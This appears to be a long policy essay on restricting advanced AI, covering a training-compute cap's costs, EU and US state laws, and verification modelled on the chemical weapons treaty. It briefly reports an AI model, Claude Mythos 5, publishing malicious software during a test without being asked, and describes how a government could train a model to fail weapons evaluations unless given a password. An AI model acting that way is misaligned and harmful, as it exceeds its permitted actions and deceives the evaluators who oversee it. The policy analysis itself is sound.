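required reduction in risk = cost of the cap / cost of the catastrophe

Suppose, very crudely, that the world economy produces $100 trillion a year and that each of 8 billion lives is worth $1 million, so extinction would cost $8,000 trillion. The table shows how much a ten-year cap would have to reduce the chance of extinction to be worthwhile.

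| What better AI would have added | Ten-year cost of the cap | Required reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent of world output each year | $5 trillion | 0.06 percentage points |
| An extra 3 percentage points of growth each year | About $180 trillion | 2.3 percentage points |

Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent could support the cap even in the second case if the cap removed about a quarter of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent could support it only in the first case. Better AI might also save lives. If it would have prevented 1 percent of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, a ten-year delay would result in about 6 million more deaths, adding $6 trillion to the cost at the same value per life. This would more than double the cost in the first case but barely change it in the second.

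This calculation depends less on the size of the danger than on how much of it the cap removes. A cap that only postponed a catastrophe by ten years would be worth much less, unless researchers used the time to make AI safer. Scher and colleagues warn that the treaty might fail if a country built superintelligence in secret, and they concede that governments could abuse the monitoring. They think both dangers are smaller than the dangers of continuing the race.

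A limit on self-improvement alone would slow AI progress less, because people could still train larger models and look for better methods. If AI now makes research 1.8 times as fast, as in the earlier example, a year's progress would take about 22 months if all research were done by humans again. A rule that allowed coding help and banned only unattended research would slow companies down less than that. The slowdown would grow as AI took over more of the work, so governments would probably find it easier to agree on such a rule before companies came to depend on automated research.

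## Laws that ban uses and laws that govern models

Legislators who want to prevent something entirely have usually either banned particular uses of AI or required the developers of the most capable models to find and manage dangers. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, does both. None of the main AI laws now in force caps training or bans self-improvement, though the superintelligence bills and the draft treaty would do so.

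### What the EU bans outright

Article 5 of the Act lists practices that are illegal throughout the EU. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text, which bans:

- manipulating people into harmful decisions they would not otherwise have made
- scoring people on their social behavior and then treating them badly in unrelated settings
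- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately
- inferring the emotions of employees or students, except for medical or safety reasons

The list also restricts how the police may use live facial recognition. Most of the bans apply both to companies that supply a banned system and to anyone who uses one. Violations carry the Act's largest fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

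These bans require developers to remove few capabilities because most of the bans apply only in certain settings. An employer may not use AI to tell from workers' faces whether they are angry, but a clinic may use the same software with its patients. Inspectors can enforce the workplace ban by looking at what the employer does, without testing the model. The list of banned uses does not cover self-replication, deceiving overseers or helping to build weapons.

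### A behavior ban that protects the capability

In July 2026 an EU law called the Digital Omnibus on AI added two bans to Article 5 of the Act. One covers AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), both apply from December 2, 2026.

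A supplier violates these bans if it intends its system to make such material, or if the system predictably does so and lacks reasonable safeguards. The bans therefore work as behavior red lines.

The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that the prohibition "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images. An image generator can keep the knowledge of anatomy it needs for medical illustrations. Providers can choose among safeguards such as refusal training, filters and systems that detect abuse. They can also clean the training data, which might remove some of the capability, but the law doesn't require it.

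The safeguards must match the state of the art, and must prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" the chance that the system produces it, so s can be less than 1 in the formula for expected violations. Suppliers must also correct failures that they observe or that others report to them. This standard is workable for a harm that affects one victim at a time, even when the harm is severe, but it would be too weak for a pathogen.

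It is unclear how the law applies to open-weight models. It counts only material that a system can produce "without requiring significant technical modification", and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning may or may not be significant. If that much fine-tuning is significant, a developer could legally publish a model whose safeguards a moderately skilled user can remove. If it isn't, developers of open-weight image models might have to filter their training data, and for them the behavior ban would become a capability restriction.

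### Why the EU also regulates models

Bans on uses work best when legislators can list the uses in advance, which they can't do for general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues point out that such a model's dangerous capabilities arise in training, pass to every product built on it, and may not be visible in any one product. A bank and a games company that build on the same model can't check whether it could help someone make a pathogen, but the developer can check once for all of them.

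The Act's rules for the most capable models work as follows:

1. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate other models.
2. The developer notifies the Commission once it knows that it is developing such a model.
3. It evaluates the model, partly by attacking it as an adversary would, and reduces the risks it finds. It must report serious incidents "without undue delay".
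4. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details.

The code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they promise to set criteria for acceptable risk and use them when deciding whether to develop, release or use a model. These promises resemble the companies' own if-then commitments and could lead a developer to withhold a model or not build it. But each company sets its own criteria, and the code binds only those who sign it. Signing also doesn't create a legal presumption that a company has complied with the Act. Only an official technical standard could do that, and Schwab and colleagues found that none existed yet for general-purpose models.

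The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists powers to examine a model, require measures against its risks, and have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, but it can restrict capability by having a model withdrawn, without showing that anyone has committed a banned act.

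The Act doesn't cover research, testing or development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. A model that a company uses only for its own research may therefore fall outside the rules, even if it is part of a self-improvement loop. The intrusions of July 2026 happened during testing.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments to the Act postponed many of the EU's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, to 2027 and 2028, but left the timetable for the model rules unchanged. The amendments also made the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the model rules, solely responsible for supervising most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

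### State laws and the June executive order

American states have required less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Their main duties, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), are to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers.

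The governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid disasters that killed many people or did more than $500 million in damage, and would have let the state's attorney general sue those who failed to.

California's *SB 53* requires a large developer to implement its framework as well as publish it. The company's promises therefore have some legal force while they remain in the framework, but the company chooses its own thresholds and can revise them. In February 2026, a month after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

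Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the law with New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect the same day, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

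The federal government has relied on cooperation. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the National Security Agency to use classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory license. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, Trump had pulled an earlier version over fears that it would make American companies less competitive. The consulting firm EY notes that several leading developers had already agreed in May to provide early access.

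| Measure | What it requires | Does it restrict a capability? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 5 | Nobody may supply or use AI for the listed practices | Generally no |
| EU, rules for the most capable models | Evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports | Not automatically, but the Commission can have a model withdrawn |
| California, SB 53 | Frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports | No |
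| New York, RAISE Act | Frameworks, incident reports | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Independent audits from 2028 | No |
| US executive order | Nothing mandatory; it offers early government access | No, though officials help choose who gets a model first |

The government restricted capabilities even without a federal licensing rule. Ten days after Trump signed the order, officials used export controls against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

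### What twenty jurisdictions prohibit

Schwab and colleagues studied governments that have no frontier developer to regulate. Their twenty jurisdictions include Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom, with the EU counted as one. Five researchers read the original texts of laws, official guidance, strategies and bills, using AI models to help extract and translate them. They recorded each provision separately and marked a rule as absent only after completing a standard search. Outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction.

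Of the 127 prohibitions identified as of July 30, 2026, 90 target a use of AI, 24 target a capability and 13 target a harmful outcome. About half of the bans on uses are legally binding, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. Ten of the 24 capability bans come from the United Arab Emirates, which mostly relies on guidance about what developers "should" do.

Only one of the 127 prohibitions concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None concerns offensive hacking, and none takes effect at a set capability threshold. The true numbers may be higher, because the study left out military and national security law. It also counted provisions without measuring their strength, and the jurisdictions are not a representative sample.

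Enforcement is weak even where a ban exists. More than half of the prohibitions don't specify who would notice a violation, and only about eight name a monitor other than the regulated party. Absolute bans specify a means of detection less often than conditional ones, and 27 of the 39 absolute bans specify none. Absolute bans tend to appear in criminal codes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints, while conditional bans are usually part of regulatory systems that already have inspectors.

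Governments seem to ban uses mainly because they already have police, courts and regulators who can enforce the bans. A government with no frontier developer in its country also has little control over how companies in California or China train their models, but it can punish people at home who misuse those models.

### The case for regulating use alone

Some people make a serious case that governments should only ban uses. If one company withholds an ability, an open-weight model may offer it within months, but a law against fraud applies whichever model the fraudster used. The programmer Jeremy Howard, whom Willison (2024) quotes, also argues that the creator of a model can no more guarantee harmless use than the developer of a web browser or word processor can.

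Whether an output is harmful also depends on what someone does with it. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, praises American regulators for pursuing people who post fake reviews rather than model developers. A model cannot distinguish a real customer who wants help with a review from a spammer, but investigators can find out whether the reviewer bought the product.

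Existing law covers much of this conduct. a16z's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* compares AI to a hammer: the law punishes someone who hurts a person with one but doesn't regulate how hammers are made. Legislators can fill any gaps with narrow laws. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, find that nearly all American states have banned sexual deepfakes made without consent.

Rules on development could also concentrate power. Howard warns that if every developer needs lawyers and auditors, only big companies will be able to build general-purpose models.

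Those who make this case often have a stake in it. The venture capital firm a16z invests in AI companies, DeepLearning.AI teaches people to build with AI, and Howard develops open AI tools. This doesn't make them wrong, and large developers have a stake too, since they can afford to comply with rules that would burden smaller competitors.

But regulating uses isn't necessarily less burdensome than regulating models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that it can be at least as onerous, because the costs fall on everyone who adopts AI and so discourage adoption. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* similarly argues that use-based rules sound friendlier to markets but often apply much more widely. The EU's experience supports this. It had to postpone its rules on high-risk uses, which cover a great many companies,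 while its rules on the most capable models went ahead.

### Irreversible harm and acts that nobody intended

Penalties and compensation come too late for irreversible harms, and the threat of them doesn't deter someone who expects to die or never to be caught. If a person whose assets total $50,000 causes a pandemic that does $1 trillion in damage, a court can recover at most one twenty-millionth of the loss from them. The attacker has broken the law, but the developer may have been the only party that could have prevented the harm cheaply, by adding a safeguard before release.

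Existing law may also fail when an AI system does something that no user wanted. The hammer comparison fails here because a hammer does nothing until someone swings it. When Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software during a test, nobody had asked it to attack a real company. American computer-crime law generally punishes people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally, so it may not apply. The victim could still sue for negligence, but a court would then have to decide whether the developer had tested and contained the model properly. Without rules for development set in advance, the court would decide this only after the harm.

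A witness before Canada's Parliament (testimony on openparliament.ca) argued that some extreme risks come "irreducibly" from the model. The witness said that nobody can list everything people will do with ChatGPT, so regulators who take on one use at a time will never catch up. The argument is convincing for pathogens and loss of control but much less so for fake reviews, which regulators can deal with as they appear.

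Even governments that oppose regulating AI development accept some restrictions on access to capabilities. The June executive order directs prosecutors to pursue people who hack with AI, as advocates of regulating use would recommend. But it also provides for officials and developers to choose together which trusted partners get early access to the models that are best at hacking.

### Regulating the company

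Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI developers as organizations. The rules would apply to companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing power. In 2025 they expected this to cover five to ten American firms. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

They object to thresholds based on training compute because it is a poor guide to ability. OpenAI's o1-mini, from 2024, was better at programming than many larger models, yet it would almost certainly have fallen below California's proposed threshold. Models can also improve by using more computing power on each answer. And a fixed threshold, like the cap in the draft treaty, covers fewer capable models as training methods become more efficient.

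Even adding up the operations is difficult. Regulators would have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computing power used to generate artificial training data. They would also have to decide whether the rules apply to a small model built on a more efficient design that a regulated model discovered. Companies would have a reason to prefer answers that kept their models below the threshold.

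Ball and Ramakrishnan don't think regulators can simply switch to thresholds based on dangerous behavior, because researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. One purpose of regulation is to answer these questions before the danger is obvious.

Rules for companies can cover what rules for finished models don't, such as how a developer protects its secrets, runs its tests and guards against sabotage by its own staff. They would suit handling incidents like those of July 2026 and monitoring self-improvement. They don't in themselves restrict capability, though legislators could attach requirements ranging from disclosure to licensing.

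The weakness of this approach is that a small company can release a dangerous model. The company might copy a larger model's abilities by training on that model's answers, or fine-tune an open-weight model until the safeguards stop working. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules on models and uses still have a role. California already combines the approaches: it defines a frontier model by its training and gives large developers extra duties.

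### What compliance costs

The best-known cost estimates date from 2021 and cover only the EU's rules on high-risk uses, since the proposed AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models at the time. The European Commission expected compliance to cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, estimated a total cost of €31 billion over five years, and up to €400,000 for a small company deploying one high-risk system. Much of the €400,000 was for setting up a quality management system, which many companies already have.

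These figures are old, and the EU has since conceded that compliance was a heavier burden than it expected. It blames late technical standards and member states that were slow to set up their authorities.

Suppose, for illustration, that a frontier developer needs 50 people to write frameworks, run the required tests and report incidents. If each costs $400,000 a year, the total is $20 million, which is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year and 4 percent for one that takes in $500 million. A startup with $5 million could not pay this, so the size thresholds in the state laws matter, and Howard's warning applies more to rules without them.

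Withholding a model costs far more than reporting on it. If a new model would bring in $12 billion a year, keeping it off the market for a month could cost $1 billion, or 50 times the annual cost of compliance.

Penalties have to be large enough to make compliance worthwhile. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, while the EU's 3 percent would be $600 million for the company with $20 billion in revenue. If regulators detect one violation in ten, the expected fine is $100,000 in New York and $60 million in the EU. A company that cared only about fines would spend $20 million on compliance to avoid the EU fine but not the New York one. Companies also worry about their reputations and lawsuits, and New York's law probably depends more on those worries than on its fines.

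### Making society harder to harm

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan would put more effort into societal resilience, which they call the most neglected defense against AI risks. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change, so they urge reform of institutions.

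Resilience acts on a quantity that the formula for violations leaves out:

expected harm = expected violations × average harm per violation

If hospitals restore their systems from backups in a day instead of ten, a successful attack does perhaps a tenth of the damage. The benefit is the same whether the attacker used a gated model, an open-weight model or no AI at all. Faster recovery doesn't require restricting any capability, and defenders can use the strongest models.

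The June executive order includes some measures of this kind. It sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, and directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

Resilience can't enforce a red line, because it limits the damage from violations without preventing them. How far it can replace enforcement depends on how quickly defenders can act. A software company can often repair a flaw within days of learning about it. But Amodei thinks a defense against an engineered virus would take years even in the best case, so governments would still need to prevent the first violation.

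## The chemical weapons treaty and the checking of an AI agreement

Governments already enforce a ban in an industry full of dual-use goods. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, outlaws chemical weapons in 193 countries, which still make and sell large quantities of chemicals that could poison people. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they comply.

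### A ban on purposes

Article II of the treaty, as published on the OPCW's website, counts all toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". Even then, the types and quantities have to fit the purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons, so a water treatment plant can legally use chlorine that would be illegal in an artillery shell.

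The condition about types and quantities makes the ban easier to enforce, because inspectors can count a company's drums of a chemical even though they can't see what the company intends to do with them. If an ink maker holds ten years' supply of a chemical that is also a precursor of mustard gas, inspectors have a reason to ask why.

The criterion also covers unlisted chemicals. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was on none of the Convention's lists, but using it as a weapon was still illegal. Members later added Novichok agents to the strictest list, a change dated June 7, 2020, in the OPCW's official text.

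This is a use red line, so it doesn't stop chemists from learning how nerve agents work.

### Lists, limits and inspections

With the criterion alone, inspectors would have to search a whole industry, so the Convention adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules. According to UK government guidance (2016), the schedules rank chemicals roughly by commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare. A fourth category covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals.

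| Category | Example | Declaration required | Routine inspection possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Any production, except under 100 grams a year for research or medicine | At every declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | Above 1 tonne a year (less for the more toxic chemicals) | Above 10 tonnes a year |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Above 30 tonnes a year | Above 200 tonnes a year |
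| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many ingredients of plastics and drugs | Above 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Above 200 tonnes a year |

Only Schedule 1 chemicals have a production limit. According to NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention, a country may hold no more than 1 tonne of them in total for permitted purposes, and may acquire no more than 1 tonne a year. It may send them only to another member, after giving 30 days' notice. The WTO's *International export regulations and controls* adds that the recipient may not pass them on to a third country. These limits are the closest the Convention comes to a capability restriction, and they affect industry little because the chemicals have almost no commercial use.

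The fourth category covers plants that make ordinary organic chemicals, because they can often switch to making others. According to the American rules in vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, these declarations are meant to identify facilities capable of producing chemical warfare agents or their precursors. The Convention allows plants to have this capability but requires that it be monitored.

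On a routine visit, inspectors check that the plant's declaration is accurate and that its activities are legal. Any member can also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another country, as WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2025) explains. No member requested one in the Convention's first 25 years.

### One chemical under the rules

Thiodiglycol is a solvent for inks and dyes, and also a precursor of mustard gas. The American list, in a copy on CustomsMobile, has it as the thirteenth entry in Schedule 2. What a company must do depends on how much it makes:

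- At 0.8 tonnes a year, it has nothing to declare.
- At 5 tonnes, it sends a declaration every year, but inspectors don't make routine visits.
- At 50 tonnes, it also receives a first inspection within a year of its initial declaration, according to NACWC's *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*, and may receive more later.

The rules for Schedule 2 also cover companies that process or consume the chemical. An ink factory that uses 12 tonnes a year is open to inspection even if it makes none. The annex reproduced in FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires each government to report national totals for production, processing, consumption, imports and exports, with the trade broken down by country.

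Inspectors can use these figures to look for missing material. Suppose that the company making 50 tonnes starts the year with 4 tonnes in stock, sells 33 at home, exports 15 and ends the year with 5. It should have 6 tonnes left, so 1 tonne is missing. The cause could be a spill, a measurement error or a diversion to a weapons program. The missing tonne is 2 percent of production. At a plant that made 5,000 tonnes, 2 percent would be 100 tonnes, so inspectors need more accurate records at larger plants.

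The company faces no production limit and could make 5,000 tonnes if it had lawful customers for them. It does have to file paperwork and accept inspections, and it loses some sales because members may not export thiodiglycol, except in weak mixtures, to the few countries outside the Convention.

Inspections are also fairly rare. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) supported a return to 241 industry inspections a year. Several thousand plants are open to inspection, so at that rate inspectors would visit each one less than once a decade on average, though they visit riskier plants more often.

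The treaty's record is good but imperfect. By 2023 the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. But Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013, including chlorine, which is not on the treaty's schedules of controlled chemicals. Routine inspections of industry offer little protection when a government lies about its own army.

### Germs and nuclear material

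The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans purposes in much the same way. It forbids germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, points out that the convention has 189 members but no independent body to inspect them. The Soviet Union joined and then ran an enormous secret weapons program. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and could expose commercial and defense secrets.

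Biology is harder to inspect partly because germs grow. Bacteria that double every half hour increase about a millionfold in 10 hours, so a limit in tonnes, or even grams, would mean little. The equipment is also ordinary, and Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that earlier efforts even considered restrictions on breweries. He also cites the American bombing of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan in 1998 as a warning about judging a site from a distance. The United States suspected chemical weapons because a soil sample was said to contain a precursor of the nerve agent VX, but a plant that makes medicines from germs would be at least as hard to judge from outside.

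Nuclear safeguards work because a nuclear bomb requires scarce material that only large and unusual facilities can make. In countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency track uranium and plutonium from plant to plant with seals, cameras and measurements. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. A country may run reactors, and even enrichment plants, as long as inspectors can account for the material.

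Training a frontier model resembles making bomb material, since it takes thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity. But the finished model is more like a germ, because anyone with a copy can make more at almost no cost.

### What one state could check about another's AI

Two studies examine how rival governments could check each other's AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares three goals: finding AI chips, confirming that nobody is using known chips for a large training run, and confirming that evaluations are authentic. Scher later led the work on the draft treaty that would cap training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews and concentrates on activities that use thousands of chips for several months.

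| Rule | What inspectors would examine | What a state might hide | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training compute | Chips, data centers and records of what the chips did | Smuggled chips, or a training run disguised as other work | Inspectors could count chips now, but checking their work needs research |
| Required evaluations | The model, the tests and the results | A different model from the one in use | Basic tools are close, but the tests themselves are immature |
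| Ban on a behavior in use | Every running copy, with its requests and answers | One copy running elsewhere without safeguards | Mostly research |

#### Computing power

Inspectors could start by visiting data centers to count the chips and install cameras that would show if any were removed. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centers, because the supply chain is narrow and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites.

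Inspectors who know where the chips are still don't know what they are being used for. A data center could keep a register of its work, and inspectors could verify enough of it to show that the unverified chip time is too little for a forbidden run. The precision they need depends on the cap. At the speed assumed earlier for Nvidia's H100, 10,000 chips perform about 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations a year.

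| Cap on a training run | Share of the year's work inspectors must account for | Hidden chips that could reach the cap in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 68 percent | About 3,200 |
| 10²⁴ operations | 99.7 percent | About 32 |

A strict cap is much harder to verify than a loose one. The methods that Baker and colleagues study are meant for much larger operations than 32 chips in a basement, so enforcing a cap as low as the draft treaty's would need more intrusive inspections.

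Inspectors could verify the register by rerunning samples of the work, but they would need a data center that both countries trusted with their secrets. A check based on power use alone would probably be too easy to fool. Scher and Thiergart see more promise in limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal links but an external link too slow for training. The chips could still answer text requests, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

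#### Evaluations

To verify an evaluation, inspectors have to know that the test was fair and that the developer tested the right model. Some newer chips have a protected mode that could help:

1. Both countries approve the test code.
2. The chip runs the code on the model without showing the model's parameters to the inspectors.
3. Only the results come out, with a digital fingerprint of the model.
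4. Inspectors compare the fingerprint with those of the models in use.

Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of this soon, but warned that existing chips might not withstand tampering by a well-funded state. Even with better chips, a government could secretly train its model to fail weapons questions during the evaluation but answer them when given a password. It could also keep training the model after the evaluation, although that would change the fingerprint.

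#### Behavior in use

A ban on behavior is the hardest of these rules to check from abroad, because inspectors would have to know about every running copy of a model. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's parameters inside one data center with strong security, and monitoring that center closely. Software could do the monitoring, since few governments would let a rival read their citizens' conversations.

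But a government that wanted to break the rule could keep a second copy of the model. A server with eight H100s, enough to run many models, draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a few electric ovens. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws more than 12 megawatts, before cooling. Satellites and power records might reveal the cluster, but they would not reveal one server helping a military laboratory with a pathogen.

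Governments could also require models to refuse to help violate international agreements. Scher and Thiergart thought a few years of research would probably make this feasible for the AI systems of the time, but that it might be extremely difficult for later ones. The requirement would restrain a government's officials and companies more than the government itself, which could retrain its own copy of a model.

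#### People as a source of evidence

Employees might provide information that technical monitoring can't. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could start using these last three fairly quickly. A determined state could probably evade the technical layers until researchers make more progress.

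If each layer independently had a 50 percent chance of exposing a violation, six layers would have a 98 percent chance of exposing it and three would have an 88 percent chance. But a small, loyal team might defeat all three human layers at once, so their combined chance could be much lower. A refusal to cooperate would also be informative, and Baker and colleagues note that inspectors in nuclear non-proliferation can treat it as a sign of a violation.

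### Whether a behavior ban becomes a limit on chips

Some people conclude that a behavior ban between rivals will drift toward a limit on computing power. Neither government trusts the other's account of what its models do, and either could switch the safeguards off after the inspectors left. Chips and power stations are much harder to conceal. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar choice in 1972, when they limited missile launchers instead of warheads because satellites could count only the launchers.

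Scher and Thiergart thought an ideal agreement might let governments approve AI projects on the basis of a safety case. But they considered the science too undeveloped to analyze such a rule, so their study used limits on training compute as a proxy.

Inspectors could arguably verify evaluations too. Baker and colleagues argue that most of the verification work is the same whatever the rule, because inspectors first have to establish which models, data and code a country used. Once they can do that, they can test a model's ability to help with weapons as well as count the operations used to train it.

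On this view, an agreement has to monitor computing power but doesn't have to cap it. Under the chemical treaty, a company may make as much thiodiglycol as it can lawfully use, provided it declares the amount and admits inspectors. An AI developer could likewise train a model of any size if it declared the run and the model passed the required tests. Better verification might even make it possible to loosen existing restrictions. Baker and colleagues point out that American export controls on advanced chips block harmless uses along with military ones in more than a dozen countries, and that checks on how buyers use the chips might replace some of these bans.

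The reply is convincing for models that companies release to the public, since inspectors can compare the tested model with the released one, but it is much weaker for a government's secret use of its own models. Inspectors can count chips today, while secure evaluations still need research. Governments that wanted an agreement within a year or two would therefore probably have to rely on limits on computing power. If they funded the research first, they could rely more on tests.

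### Whether governments would agree

Lewis thinks calls for an agreement on AI and biological weapons are "disconnected from reality". Governments would first have to see the same danger and agree to act on it, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban Missile Crisis. He thinks China believes it can manage the risks without pausing development, and might enter talks mainly to slow the United States down. He notes that in conventional arms talks China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. He would also include few countries in the negotiations, because each additional one makes agreement harder.

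Lewis's warning about thresholds is a good reason to be careful with a cap on computing power, which would most restrict whichever country had the most chips. His argument about the danger itself is less persuasive. He thinks biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, since they may infect the attacker, and that AI doesn't change this. The risk of infection may deter an army, but not someone who expects to die. He also counts only a salad bar and a subway car as past targets, omitting Japan's attacks on China in the Second World War and the anthrax letters of 2001.

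Two international lawyers, Koh and Walton (2026), take the opposite position in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, arguing that AI company leaders' own warnings make international legal efforts to regulate the technology urgent. Koh has already worked on one approach that doesn't depend on a treaty. During the COVID-19 pandemic, he and other experts formed the Oxford Process, which publishes statements on how existing international law applies to cyberattacks. According to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, more than 100 leaders in the field signed each statement, and the group plans to address AI too. Such statements can clarify that a government is responsible for an attack, but they don't give anyone the right to inspect its data centers.

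Governments could also add AI to existing agreements. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that efforts to strengthen the convention must cover risks from AI. But the convention has no inspectors, so adding AI to it would still leave nobody to check compliance.

### How the OPCW is preparing for AI

The chemical weapons treaty has inspectors, and they have begun to prepare for AI. Fifteen experts from 14 member countries produced OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March. The United States and the European Union helped pay for the work, and China hosted one of the meetings, so countries can cooperate on technical matters even when a new treaty is impossible.

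The experts found that AI tools for planning chemical synthesis could reduce the time and expertise needed to design toxic chemicals. Automated laboratories that customers control remotely could also change the signs that inspectors look for, since a weapons program might need fewer skilled chemists.

None of the group's 16 recommendations would limit what an AI model can do. Instead, the OPCW would keep a list of companies that offer AI synthesis tools, paying special attention to those anyone can use without verification, and warn the companies about the risks. It would also draw up signs of misuse for national authorities, such as unusual patterns of queries on a synthesis platform or purchases of toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason.

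The group wants the OPCW to use AI itself. One system would translate declarations, extract the figures and store them in a searchable database, and experts would approve every record. Other software could check for inconsistencies, such as a shipment of thiodiglycol that the exporting country declared and the importing country did not.

The most important recommendation for the schedules is to use AI to search for new ways of making known chemical weapons, especially from unlisted chemicals. The general purpose criterion already forbids using these routes for weapons. But inspectors on routine visits look for listed chemicals and large volumes, so they could miss a small plant that used only unlisted chemicals. The OPCW would have to guard the results closely, because they would be just as useful to someone trying to evade its inspectors.
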